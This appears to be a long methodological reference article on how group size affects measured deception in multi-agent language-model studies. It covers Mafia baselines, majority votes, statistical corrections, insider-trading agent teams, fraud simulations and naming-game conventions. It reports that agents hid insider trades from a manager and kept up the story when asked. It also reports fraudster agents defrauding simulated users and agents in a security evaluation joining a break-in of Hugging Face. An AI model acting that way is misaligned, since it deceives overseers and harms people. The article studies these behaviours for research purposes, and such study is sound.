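A mafioso left alone has won, so w(1) = 1. The recurrence then gives w(3) = 2/3 (67%), w(5) = 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15 (53%), w(7) = 16/35 (46%) and w(9) = 128/315 (41%). Migdał's *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010) derives the same recurrence and the same value for nine players.

Even numbers behave differently. With two players left, the vote is a tie and a coin toss decides it, so w(2) = 1/2.

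| Players | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso wins | 66.7% | 37.5% | 53.3% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 27.3% | 40.6% | 24.6% |

A lone mafioso must survive four votes in a game of either eight or nine players, but is more likely to survive each vote with nine because there is one more citizen. A tenth player adds a fifth vote. In Migdał's example, a lone mafioso wins 37.5% of the time in a group of four and 40.6% of the time in a group of nine. A researcher who compared four agents with nine and saw the deceiver win slightly more often might credit its skill, even though the rules alone would produce that increase.

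Small changes in the rules change these baselines a lot. If the mafioso wins as soon as the citizens no longer outnumber the mafia, its chance of winning a four-player game is 75% instead of 37.5%, while its chances in games with an odd number of players stay the same. With two mafiosi among eight players and random voting, the citizens win 45% of games if play starts with a vote and 23% if it starts with a night attack. The villagers' 70% win rate in Fauchard and colleagues' eight-player Werewolf should therefore be compared with a baseline calculated from that game's exact rules.

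Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that random voting is the citizens' best strategy when none of them has special information. The citizens can force a random choice by having every player announce a number at the same moment and using the sum to pick the victim. They can't do better because the mafiosi can copy whatever an ordinary citizen would do. This result holds only if players' behavior doesn't reveal their roles. Language-model agents talk and may reveal a good deal about their roles, so a gap between their results and the random-voting baseline measures persuasion and detection together.

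The baseline can also show which side is responsible for a result. In Curvo's game, with three traitors among ten players, a loyal agent that voted at random on the first day would pick a traitor 33% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's loyal agents did better than this, at 56%, and GPT-4o's did far worse, at 10%. The baseline is rough because the share of traitors among the survivors changes during play, but the GPT-4o traitors clearly owed much of their success to the loyal agents' poor votes. With three traitors among twenty players, the first-day baseline would be 16%.

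A researcher who enlarges such a game must decide how many deceivers to include. Migdał's recurrence for several mafiosi shows how much depends on the choice:

| Players | 3 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mafioso | 66.7% | 40.6% | 31.8% |
| A third of the players | 66.7% | 88.6% | 95.0% |

The deceivers' win rate can change with group size even when nobody plays any better or worse. As the group grows, the rate falls if the number of deceivers is fixed and rises if their share is fixed. Braverman and colleagues show that in the game Mafia, the odds stay comparable when the number of mafiosi grows with the square root of the group's size. For example, two mafiosi among eleven players win 65% of games, and one among three wins 67%.

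The square-root rule fails once the citizens have a detective, a player who secretly learns one other player's allegiance each night. With even one detective, the mafia needs a constant share of the players to keep its chances comparable. The neutral choice therefore depends on how quickly the honest agents can gather information, and neither a fixed number nor a fixed share is neutral in general.

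### Majority votes

Groups often turn individual judgements into one decision, and a majority rule can magnify a change in those judgements. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, five agents try to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each has seen only some of the moves, but one knows the answer. Each story is run twice, and that agent reports the answer honestly in one run and defends a false location in the other. After three rounds of discussion, the researchers count the votes of the other four agents, and a majority needs at least three. They ran 120 of these story pairs with each of three models.

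Under deception, true votes fell by 50.6 points, from 75.0% to 24.4%, and truth majorities fell by 58.3 points, from 72.5% to 14.2%. The magnification looks smaller in percentage points than in the proportional losses given earlier, where 32.5% of the true votes survived but only 19.5% of the truth majorities did.

If each of four agents votes for the truth with probability v, independently of the others, then

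chance of a truth majority = 4v³(1 − v) + v⁴.

For v = 75.0%, this gives 73.8%, close to the 72.5% observed without deception. For v = 24.4%, it gives 4.7%, well below the observed 14.2%. The true votes must therefore have clustered in certain runs instead of being independent, partly because some stories and models were easier than others and partly because the agents influenced one another. When the deceiver lied, the three agents who had not seen the last move endorsed its account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's account in 25.4%. In further runs with GPT-5.5, the deceiver left before the discussion began, and its false testimony still lowered the rate of majorities for the truth by 46.7 points compared with no testimony.

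The effect of a majority rule also depends on the number of voters. Suppose that deception lowers each voter's chance of choosing the truth from 60% to 40%. With independent votes and a simple majority, the group's success rate falls from 65% to 35% with three voters, from 73% to 27% with nine, and from 98% to 2% with 101. If deception instead lowers each voter's chance from 80% to 60%, the group's success rate falls from 90% to 65% with three voters, but only from almost 100% to 98% with 101. A large electorate therefore exaggerates a change in individual accuracy if it crosses 50% and hides it otherwise.

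Adding voters can also change the share of votes needed for a majority. When three observers who had seen none of the moves joined the four voters, a majority took four votes out of seven (57%) instead of three out of four (75%). If every voter chose the truth with probability one half, that change alone would raise the rate of truth majorities from 31% to 50%. In the experiment, majorities for both the truth and the false location became rarer when the observers joined the discussion, and those for the false location fell by 90%. The lower threshold cannot explain these declines, but the observers' votes may, since the observers rarely adopted anyone's testimony.

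Publishing individual votes beside group outcomes lets readers separate the two effects. It also helps to report how a group failed, because a false majority and a lack of consensus are very different failures for anyone who would act on the group's answer. Of the 309 runs in which deception was present and no truth majority formed, 156 ended in a majority for the false location and 152 in no consensus.

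### Corrections and what they lose

Counting lies per opportunity removes differences in how often a lie was possible. It can also reveal a change that the overall rate hides. In the Diner's Dilemma, DeepSeek-v3.2 broke 50% of its promises with three or four agents and 80% with five. An agent can lie selfishly whenever it has announced the cheap dish, and DeepSeek did so in none of three such cases with three agents, one of four with four, and all five with five. With three agents, all its lies helped the group at its own expense. The model's choices changed here, so the arithmetic of group size is not the explanation.

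However, each of these rates rests on three to five decisions, so the correction reduces precision. It also leaves out how often temptation arises, which is needed to estimate the total amount of deception. Finally, the researchers identified opportunities by assuming that the other agents keep their word, which may not be true of a real group.

Reweighting keeps every case but gives it the same importance at every size. Statisticians call this standardisation:

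standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where each r is the deception rate in one kind of case and the weights w are fixed and add up to one. Suppose GPT-5 follows one of the two rules that fit its results in the Volunteer's Dilemma and keeps its word whenever nobody else has offered to volunteer. Its rate is then 0% in those cases and 50% in the others. If the first kind gets a weight of 10% at every group size, the standardised rate is 45% throughout, while the raw rate climbs from 33.3% with three agents to 45% with ten.

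The choice of weights can determine whether the overall deception rate rises or falls. Suppose deception rises from 20% to 40% in one kind of case and falls from 60% to 50% in another. With equal weights, the overall rate rises from 40% to 45%. With weights of 10% and 90%, it falls from 56% to 49%. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the data and publish the rate for each kind of case. A fixed mix also cannot predict how much deception a larger group will produce, because the real mix will change with the group. And it requires cases that match across group sizes, which El Farol Bar does not clearly provide.

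Rescaling the payoffs keeps the reward for lying constant. With five diners, an agent gains $3.80 by ordering the expensive dish. To keep that gain with ten, a researcher could make the expensive dish cost $12 more than the cheap one instead of $6, but the other diners would then lose a total of $10.80 instead of $4.80. Alternatively, the researcher could keep the $6 difference and reduce the extra enjoyment from $5 to $4.40, but each other diner would then lose $0.60 instead of $1.20. The researcher can't choose prices that keep both the harm to each person and the total harm constant when the number of people changes. Running both versions would show whether the conclusion depends on how the payoffs are rescaled.

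Subtracting the random-play baseline removes the odds built into the game. If a mafioso won 75% of games with three players and 60% with nine, its raw win rate would fall by 15 points, but its lead over random play would grow from 8 points to 19. These leads are not quite comparable, because a perfect player could beat the baseline by only 33 points in the small game but by 59 in the large one. The mafioso would achieve 25% of the possible improvement in the small game and 33% in the large one. Even after subtraction, we cannot tell whether the deceiver became more convincing or the citizens less observant. For broken promises in a two-action game, subtraction does not change the trend, because the baseline is 50% at every group size.

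## What happens to deception when agents really interact in larger groups?

Interacting agents can persuade, copy and warn one another, so group size could affect their deception in ways the formulas leave out. The evidence so far does not show whether it does, because most studies that vary the number of agents also vary their roles or incentives. One study multiplied its population by ten and kept the share of deceivers the same, but it measured how many agents fell for a fraud, not how many chose to deceive.

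### Four to eight players

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, with Meta's Llama 3.2 playing every role. The crew moves between rooms to finish tasks while the impostors kill its members. When an agent finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors speak in three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once they match the crew in number.

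The researchers ran 100 games in each of eleven configurations. They probably tested every way to divide four to eight players into one, two or three impostors and a larger crew, since there are eleven.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of winning when the other factors stay the same. Additional impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances, while a larger crew improved them slightly. Crews that ejected more players also won more often, but the number of discussions and the length of the speeches made almost no difference. The paper plots these estimates but doesn't give their values.

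The estimate for crew size leaves out part of the effect of group size. The regression holds the number of ejections constant, but larger crews wait longer before their first discussion and first ejection, so some of the effect of a larger crew appears in the estimate for ejections instead. Win rates would change with group size even if everyone voted at random, as the Mafia baselines show.

The researchers had Google's Gemini label the agents' remarks for deception. Of the deceptive remarks, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. On a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time. The two human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even people find it hard to separate vague talk from deceptive talk.

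These percentages describe the mix of deceptive remarks. Milkowski and Weninger do not report what share of all remarks was deceptive, or how the mix varied with the number of players, so the paper has no deception rates to compare between groups of four and eight agents.

They do report that equivocation rose with the number of ejections, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match), and they interpret this as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections contained more talk. Every ejection requires a meeting, and every survivor speaks up to three times per meeting, so four agents produce up to 12 remarks and eight produce up to 24. A count of equivocal remarks per game would rise with both ejections and group size, even if each remark were no more likely to be equivocal.

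Comparing all the small games with all the large ones would also mix a change in group size with a change in the number of impostors. If the researchers ran all eleven possible configurations equally often, the four-player games had one impostor on average and the eight-player games had two. A cleaner comparison would use only the games with one impostor, though the impostor's share of the group would still fall from 25% to 12.5% as the group doubled. Another would compare one impostor among four players with two among eight, which keeps the share at 25% but gives each impostor in the larger game an ally.

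The researchers have published their data, so others could make both comparisons, using 100 games per configuration. If the impostors won 60 games in one configuration and 70 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points. Even if there were a clear trend from four to eight players, we would not know whether it continues to fifty.

### From one agent to three

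The change is much larger between one agent and a team of three. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The public recommendation is to hold a stock, but the agents also learn privately about an imminent merger. They must decide whether to trade, explain the decision to a manager and answer the manager's direct question about it. No prompt tells them to use the private information or hide it.

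In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, one agent gathered the information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and wrote the report. Each condition had 14,000 runs across seven open-weight models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

| Outcome | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the private information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
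| Hid the reason in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the story when asked, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three (persistent deception), among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Persistent deception was more common with teams than with single agents, rising from 7% to 37% of runs when the instructions stressed ethical conduct and from 60% to 83% when they were ruthless. This was mostly because the teams traded more often. Once they had traded, they were about as likely as single agents to lie about it. If the teams had traded as often as they did but lied at the single agents' rates, 59.8% of their runs would have ended in persistent deception. By this calculation, made for this reference, the extra trades account for about 29 points of the 31-point increase.

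The experiment does not show whether the number of agents caused the extra trades, because other things changed too. In the teams, the agent that traded had not gathered the private information itself, and it read a colleague's recommendation before deciding. The teams also produced more text before the decision. Researchers could separate these influences by having one agent work through all three roles in turn, or by giving three agents the same role. The study did not test teams of two, five or ten, so its results don't indicate what effect adding a fourth agent would have.

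The order of communication seems to matter less than the move to a team. In a separate test of Llama 3.1 8B under "existential pressure", a severe threat to the organisation, persistent deception occurred in 85% of runs when the three agents worked in sequence and in 78% when they discussed the decision freely.

Another possible explanation is that a team simply has three chances to give in to temptation. If single agents trade at an average rate p, and one willing agent out of three independent ones is enough for a trade, the formula for runs with at least one deceiver limits the team's rate to

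1 − (1 − p)³.

This limit holds even if p differs between models and instructions. Under existential pressure, p was 41.5%, which gives a limit of 80.0%, but the teams traded in 95.6% of runs. When the risk of detection was high, the limit was 52.7% and the teams traded in 61.5% of runs. Independent chances cannot explain the whole increase in these two conditions, so the agents' influence on one another or their division of labour must have contributed. The rates in the other three conditions were below their limits.

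Training also narrowed the gap in persistent deception between one agent and three, from 31 points to 9. After the researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, the rate fell to 16% for single agents and 30% for teams. A second stage lowered the rates to 6% and 15%, so teams still deceived more than twice as often. Because the gap changed with training, adding a fixed number of points to a single agent's rate would be a poor way to predict a team's.

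### Instructions and ways of communicating

Instructions affected deception rates in this experiment more than the number of agents did. Replacing ethical instructions with ruthless ones raised persistent deception by 53 points for single agents and 46 points for teams, while adding two agents raised it by 31 points.

Permission to lie also has a large effect when group size is fixed. The sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* had 20 agents, all running GPT-5-mini, and permission to lie raised the share of false declarations by 21 percentage points. In another test, the researchers told the agents how much of the shared natural resource remained. The overall lying rate stayed between 65% and 70%, but the agents made more empty threats and fewer attacks on someone other than the announced target. The kind of deception can therefore change while the overall rate stays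 stable, both when agents interact and when they only read about one another.

Agents' goals also affect how often they deceive, and sharing a goal does not always make them more honest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents running GPT-5.4 gather resources for a settlement and talk freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. When the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when their goals competed and 19.31% when the group was mixed.

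The difference in deception between aligned and competitive agents was 0.65 standard deviations when the researchers counted per message but 2.22 when they counted per opportunity, because the competitive agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources. For example, suppose two agents each have 100 opportunities to speak. One speaks every time and sends 28 deceptive messages, and the other speaks 40 times and sends 9 deceptive messages. Their deception rates are 28% and 22.5% per message, but 28% and 9% per opportunity. If agents in a large group speak less often, a rate per message may miss much of the change in their behavior.

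The rules of communication also affect how much deception looks planned. In the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, the agents had nearly always planned their deception where it was most common. In the resource-gathering simulation, only about 19% of the aligned agents' deceptive rounds were premeditated, compared with 80% for competitive agents (calculated from the published ratios of 1 to 4.23 and 4.01 to 1). Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold information. A game that forces every agent to announce something rules out this kind of deception.

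Results also depend on which models are in the group. When the repeated games mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as nonbinding. This produced payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An operator who adds another company's agents to a system changes the mix of models as well as the group size.

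These differences make comparisons between studies unreliable. In the one-shot tests of assigned promises, the average rate for each two-action game varied by less than nine points between three and ten agents. A 20-point gap between one team's five-agent game and another team's twenty-agent game could easily come from the instructions, the goals or the way agents communicate, rather than the number of agents.

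### Fraud among a hundred and a thousand agents

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2025) measures deception in a much larger group by simulating a social network on which some agents try to defraud the others. The fraudsters publish deceptive posts, win trust in private conversations and ask for money. The standard version has 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary users. The large version keeps the same ratio, with 100 fraudsters and 1,000 ordinary users.

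| Users defrauded | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fraudsters, 100 users | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| 100 fraudsters, 1,000 users | 7.4% | 16.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that a larger population slows the fraud but does not change its eventual extent. After 100 steps, population size made little difference to the amount of fraud. Stopping after 50 steps would have suggested that the larger population was much safer.

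However, the share of victims had not levelled off in either population by step 100. During the second half, it grew by 5.0 points in the small population and 9.1 in the large one, so the larger population might have overtaken the smaller one later. Comparing groups of different sizes after the same number of steps can confuse how fast the share grows with how high it ends up.

Noise is another problem. The 18.0% represents 18 users, and even if they had fallen for the fraud independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 27%. The paper also reports rates of 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same small set-up with the same models, DeepSeek-V3 for the fraudsters and Qwen 2.5 32B for the users. These rates span 4 points, more than the 1.5 points that separate the small and large populations. The tables don't include error bars or the number of repeated runs.

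The number of contacts per agent may also have changed. The researchers connected each pair of agents with a probability of 10%. If they kept this probability in the larger population, the average agent had about 110 contacts instead of 11. In the sustainability game, by contrast, each of the 20 agents had links to about five others. When researchers enlarge a network, they must choose whether to keep constant the number of contacts per agent or the probability of contact.

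Ren and colleagues also kept the number of fraudsters at ten and added more users:

| Users | Share defrauded | Users defrauded | Successful private conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0% | 12 | 45.8% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 15 | 45.2% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 7 | 20.6% |

The numbers of victims were calculated for this reference from the published shares. When the number of users doubled from 100 to 200, the fraudsters defrauded more users, but the share of users who were victims fell. If the ten fraudsters had always defrauded 12 users, the share would have fallen to 6.0% with 200 users and 2.4% with 500, so dilution explains much of the decline. Dilution cannot explain why the population of 500 also had fewer victims and less successful conversations.

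As in Mafia, the result depends on whether the number of deceivers or their share stays fixed. Even when the share is fixed, the harm can vary with the deceivers' positions. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, placed deceptive agents in a seven-agent system that passes answers through three layers. Three deceivers did more damage in the first layer than in the second. Those in the second layer received truthful answers, which made their own answers less deceptive. When they ignored the truthful answers, they did more damage than deceivers in the first layer.

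In both experiments, the researchers chose which agents would mislead the others, so the results show how well deception works, not how often models choose it. Ren and colleagues instructed the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but even the most cautious of the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. Because nearly every model complied, a larger population could hardly increase the number of agents that attempted fraud.

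The results suggest two ways interaction could make group size matter. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, letting them coordinate in private raised the share of victims from 17% to 41%. In another test, with DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudsters, having all the ordinary users share warnings lowered the share from 15% to 2%. A larger population contains more potential accomplices and more users who could warn others, and the experiments do not show which would have the greater effect.

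### Free-riding in groups of up to 256

Running hundreds of agents is expensive if each one calls a language model in every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this cost by having models write strategies in advance. Each model described a strategy in ordinary language, then turned it into code that played the game without further calls to the model. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models, half written to serve the group and half to serve the individual agent.

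One study tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in games where each agent can contribute to a common good or free-ride on the others. For each mixture of cooperative and selfish strategies, it drew 200 groups and measured their total payoff. In a second experiment, 512 simulated users played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the models and attitudes that had earned more. In the groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and the collective payoff was low.

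This is evidence that a population can become less cooperative through imitation even when no individual strategy changes. But the incentives also changed with group size, as they do in the Public Goods game of the one-shot tests. In this version, contributions double in value instead of growing by half, so the gain from free-riding for one round is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. In another game, at least half the agents must contribute to prevent a disaster. If each of the others had a 50% chance of contributing, one agent's contribution would be decisive 37.5% of the time in a group of four but 10% in a group of 64. (These figures are calculated from the published rules.) Unlike Isaac and colleagues' experiments with people, this comparison does not separate the effect of group size from that of the falling return on contributions.

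The agents could not communicate, so free-riding in these games was not deception. If researchers added an announcement before each action, the same method could measure broken promises in groups of hundreds. It would still not measure persuasion, because agents whose strategies are fixed in advance cannot respond to a new argument.

### Deployed populations

Agents also interact in large numbers outside controlled simulations, for example on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. To calculate a deception rate from even a complete collection of its posts, a researcher would also need to know what each agent knew when it posted, what its owner had instructed it to do and whether a person had written the post. A false post might be an honest error, a deliberate lie by the agent or something its owner told it to write.

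In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (about 58%) had taken part in the attack. This figure measures participation rather than deception, since an agent could join the attack without deceiving anyone, or mislead others without joining it.

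The 1,200 agents also can't be treated as independent trials, because they could influence one another. A different message early on might have led to a very different outcome. Assuming independence would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 61%, which is narrower than the test can support.

Suppose that in half of such populations somebody proposes an attack and 60% of the agents join, while in the other half nobody proposes one. The average participation rate is 30%, but each population has a rate of either 60% or zero. Researchers who added more agents to one population would measure its rate more precisely, but that rate would be no closer to the average. They need several separate populations to estimate how often an attack begins.

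The same limit applies to simulations. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* compares about 18,700 declarations with the actions that followed, but 20 agents acting for 40 steps can produce at most 800 in one run. Each run provides many observations of individual choices but only one of a collective outcome, such as whether the population destroys its shared resource.

Public incidents are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to investigate and report a population of agents that causes harm than one that does not. Even with a complete record of incidents, researchers could not calculate the share of populations in which agents misbehave without also counting the populations that had no incidents.

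Splitting 1,200 agents into ten separate populations of 120 would give ten observations of a collective outcome instead of one, but they would apply to the full population only if a group of 120 behaves like a group of 1,200.

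## Do populations of language models change behaviour above some size?

In some simple tasks, populations of language models change behaviour as they grow. When the agents have to agree on a word, larger populations are more predictable, and large enough ones reach the same outcome in every run. In another task, where each agent reads a list of everyone's opinions, populations of some models stop reaching agreement above a certain size. Neither task involves lying, but both show that agents following one fixed rule can behave differently in a group of ten than in a group of a thousand.

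### Agreeing on a word

The naming game is a standard model of how conventions arise without anyone in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted it for language-model agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* and found that a population could favour one word even when its members had no preference. Flint and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) used the same game to study what happens as the population grows.

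At each step, the simulation picks two agents at random. Each chooses one of two words, such as "short" or "tall", without access to the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The simulation then shows each agent its partner's choice, and each agent's memory holds its last five encounters. A run ends when at least 98% of recent encounters produce a match, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round has as many encounters as there are agents.

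The prompt in the naming game describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model must choose Player 1's word. It doesn't mention a population, so the model's input is the same kind of text whether there are three agents or a million. The payoffs don't depend on the number of agents either, unlike those in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods. Any effect of size in the naming game must therefore come from how choices spread between agents.

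### A table in place of the model

To avoid running the language model for every choice, the researchers replaced it with a table. An encounter can have four results, because the agent and its partner can each choose either word. An agent that remembers between zero and five encounters can therefore be in

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

memory states. The prompt also gives the agent's recent score, but this follows from the remembered words.

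For each memory state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded in a table the probability it assigned to each word. During a simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with those probabilities. The simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's description of the study for City St George's, University of London.

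Flint and colleagues checked this shortcut in two ways. They had Microsoft's Phi-4 choose between "his" and "her" 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters, and compared the results with the table. The results differed significantly from the table for 4 of the 64 memories, while chance alone would produce about three such differences at the 5% level. They also ran whole populations by querying the model directly, for three combinations of model and word pair, and the outcomes closely matched the simulations.

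The comparison of whole populations is fairly coarse, because it used 50 direct runs per population size, or 20 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. If 10 of 20 runs end on a given word, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 30% to 70%. Direct runs also cannot cover the largest populations. But an agent's prompt doesn't depend on the size of its population, so a table that is accurate for ten agents should also be accurate for a million.

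The method works because an agent's entire situation in this game is one of 1,365 short histories, few enough to list in a table. Agents that talk freely have far too many possible histories to list this way.

### From chance to certainty

The researchers tested eleven word pairs with four models: Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen. Every population consisted of copies of one model. With 24 agents and 1,000 runs per combination of model and word pair, populations departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways. Some strengthened a preference the agents already had, some developed a preference although the agents started out neutral, and some settled on the word the agents had initially disfavoured.

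Populations of different models could agree on different words even when the models had nearly identical starting preferences, so testing one agent at a time would not have predicted the difference. Given "her" and "his", populations of Phi-4 and Qwen tended to agree on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama tended to agree on "his".

Flint and colleagues call the word that a population comes to favour the strong word. The probability of agreeing on it rose with population size for every model and word pair. For example, GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its populations increasingly agreed on "African":

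| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that agreed on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

The October 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for three agents. A researcher who tested only three to ten agents would conclude that GPT-4o populations moderately prefer "African" and often choose the other word, but populations of a thousand agents never choose it.

The critical group size, at which the outcome becomes certain, was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". No single number of agents would therefore have been enough for every model and word pair.

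Group size could also change which word a population favoured. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Several of the deception studies described earlier use five agents, and this test would not have shown the reversal with only five.

The outcome is certain only if the population reaches agreement. Large Llama populations often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", and a few small Qwen populations failed to agree when choosing between "husband" and "wife".

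Certainty seems to grow with population size regardless of the details of the game. Flint and colleagues found the same effect with different payoffs, memory lengths and levels of randomness in the models' answers. Larger populations also developed stronger preferences in a version where agents gave each other brief reasons for their choices. That version cost much more to run, so they tested fewer population sizes and did not establish whether reversals occur in it.

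### Why size removes chance

In a small population, a few chance matches at the start can fill every agent's memory with one word. The group then agrees within a few rounds, and a repeat of the same run might well produce the other word. In a large population, these early chance effects mostly cancel out, so the model's own tendencies, even weak ones, determine the result. If each agent tossed its own coin to choose a word, the share choosing a given word would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points with ten agents, 1.6 with a thousand and 0.5 with ten thousand (calculated for this reference).

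The researchers worked out what would happen if chance vanished completely, as it would in an infinitely large population where any agent can meet any other. This is the mean-field limit. Let x_k be the share of agents that have memory k. Let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

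The left side is the rate at which the share of agents with memory k changes. On the right, −x_k removes the agents whose memory was k before their latest encounter. The double sum adds the agents whose memory is k afterwards; agents with memories i and j meet with probability x_i x_j. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting mixture always leads to the same result.

A fixed point is a mixture of memories that no longer changes, because as many agents enter each state as leave it:

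x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only that word always chooses it. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it.

For GPT-4o, full agreement on "White" and full agreement on "African" are both stable, so a large population that already used either word would keep it. But all agents start with an empty memory, which puts the population in the basin of attraction of "African". A large population therefore reaches "African" every time, while a small one can cross into the other basin by chance. The critical size is presumably larger when the starting point is close to the boundary between the basins, because a smaller random fluctuation is then enough to change the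 outcome.

Stability also helps explain Llama's reversal. In Flint and colleagues' calculations, agreement among Llama agents is stable on "gay" but not on "straight". An agent with an empty memory prefers "straight", but its later choices depend on the words it has seen, and in a large population those choices outweigh the first one. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so large Llama populations stay mixed.

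Researchers can also use the mean-field limit to decide when to stop adding agents. Once simulated populations match its prediction, larger ones should behave the same way.

### Reading a long list

Larger populations can also fail to reach agreement where smaller ones succeed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that choose between two opinions when no information favours either. Each agent reads the current opinions of the whole group instead of meeting one partner at a time. With 50 agents and 20 runs per model, some of the five models reached full agreement in every run and the others never did. Groups running a given model stopped reaching agreement above a critical size.

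The researchers describe an agent's choice with the formula

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where P is the probability that the agent adopts one of the two opinions, and m is the share of the group holding that opinion minus the share holding the other. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. If β is zero the agent chooses at random, and if β is large it nearly always joins the majority.

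Agreement requires β above 1, and for some models β falls as the group grows. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives the original critical sizes as about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and at least 1,000 for more capable models. Itkin then asked why β should depend on the number of agents, and remeasured it in six models with the original prompt.

The models followed a strong majority, such as 75% against 25%, at every group size, but they differed on weak majorities. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed these reliably at every list length, and β stayed near 1.9 for a DeepSeek model, so none of the three had a critical size. Weak majorities influenced GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B less as the list grew. Itkin estimates critical sizes of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for the other two.

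When Itkin added the number of agents holding each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling and the critical size disappeared. This suggests that the limit comes from how a model handles a long list rather than from the interaction of many agents. Similarly, when Flint and colleagues tested whether models understood the naming game, the models were worst at counting how often a player had chosen a word, even within a short memory.

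However, one of Itkin's checks complicates the explanation. GPT-4o did equally well at every group size when asked only which opinion was more common. If it was reading the same lists, it could recognise a weak majority when asked, but didn't do so reliably when choosing its own opinion. The exact critical sizes are also uncertain. The original estimate for Llama 3 is far below Itkin's for Llama 3.3, and Itkin acknowledges that his method overestimates β in small groups.

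A deception test could run into the same limit. Average rates hardly changed from three to ten agents in the one-shot test of assigned promises, but the prompt stated how many others had announced each action, the kind of summary that removed GPT-4o's critical size. Agents in a live group often have to read a transcript instead, and some models might lose track of how many others have lied or kept their word. If that changed the deception rate, adding a tally could make the change disappear.

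### Committed minorities

In social science, critical mass means the smallest share of committed people that can overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite estimates of 25% from experiments with people and as low as 0.3% from accounts of real linguistic and social change.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass in populations of four small and medium-sized open models. They started each population in full agreement on one word, such as "Green", and made some agents always say another, such as "Red". They then searched for the smallest share of committed agents that made the rest switch.

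As the population grew, this share rose in some cases and fell in others before settling at the value predicted by a mean-field equation that includes the committed agents. In small populations it could also vary considerably from run to run. In Qwen populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, the switch from "Green" to "Red" followed a more predictable course at each larger size.

Agents that researchers instruct to deceive resemble a committed minority, since the other agents cannot talk them out of it. If a few such agents can change how everyone else behaves, a small test could overestimate or underestimate the share needed. Its measurement would also be coarse. With five agents, the share can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a threshold of 21% from one of 39%, because one committed agent would fail and two would succeed in both cases. The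 comparison with deceivers is loose, though, because the committed agents only repeated a word without arguing for it.

### What copying would do to a deception rate

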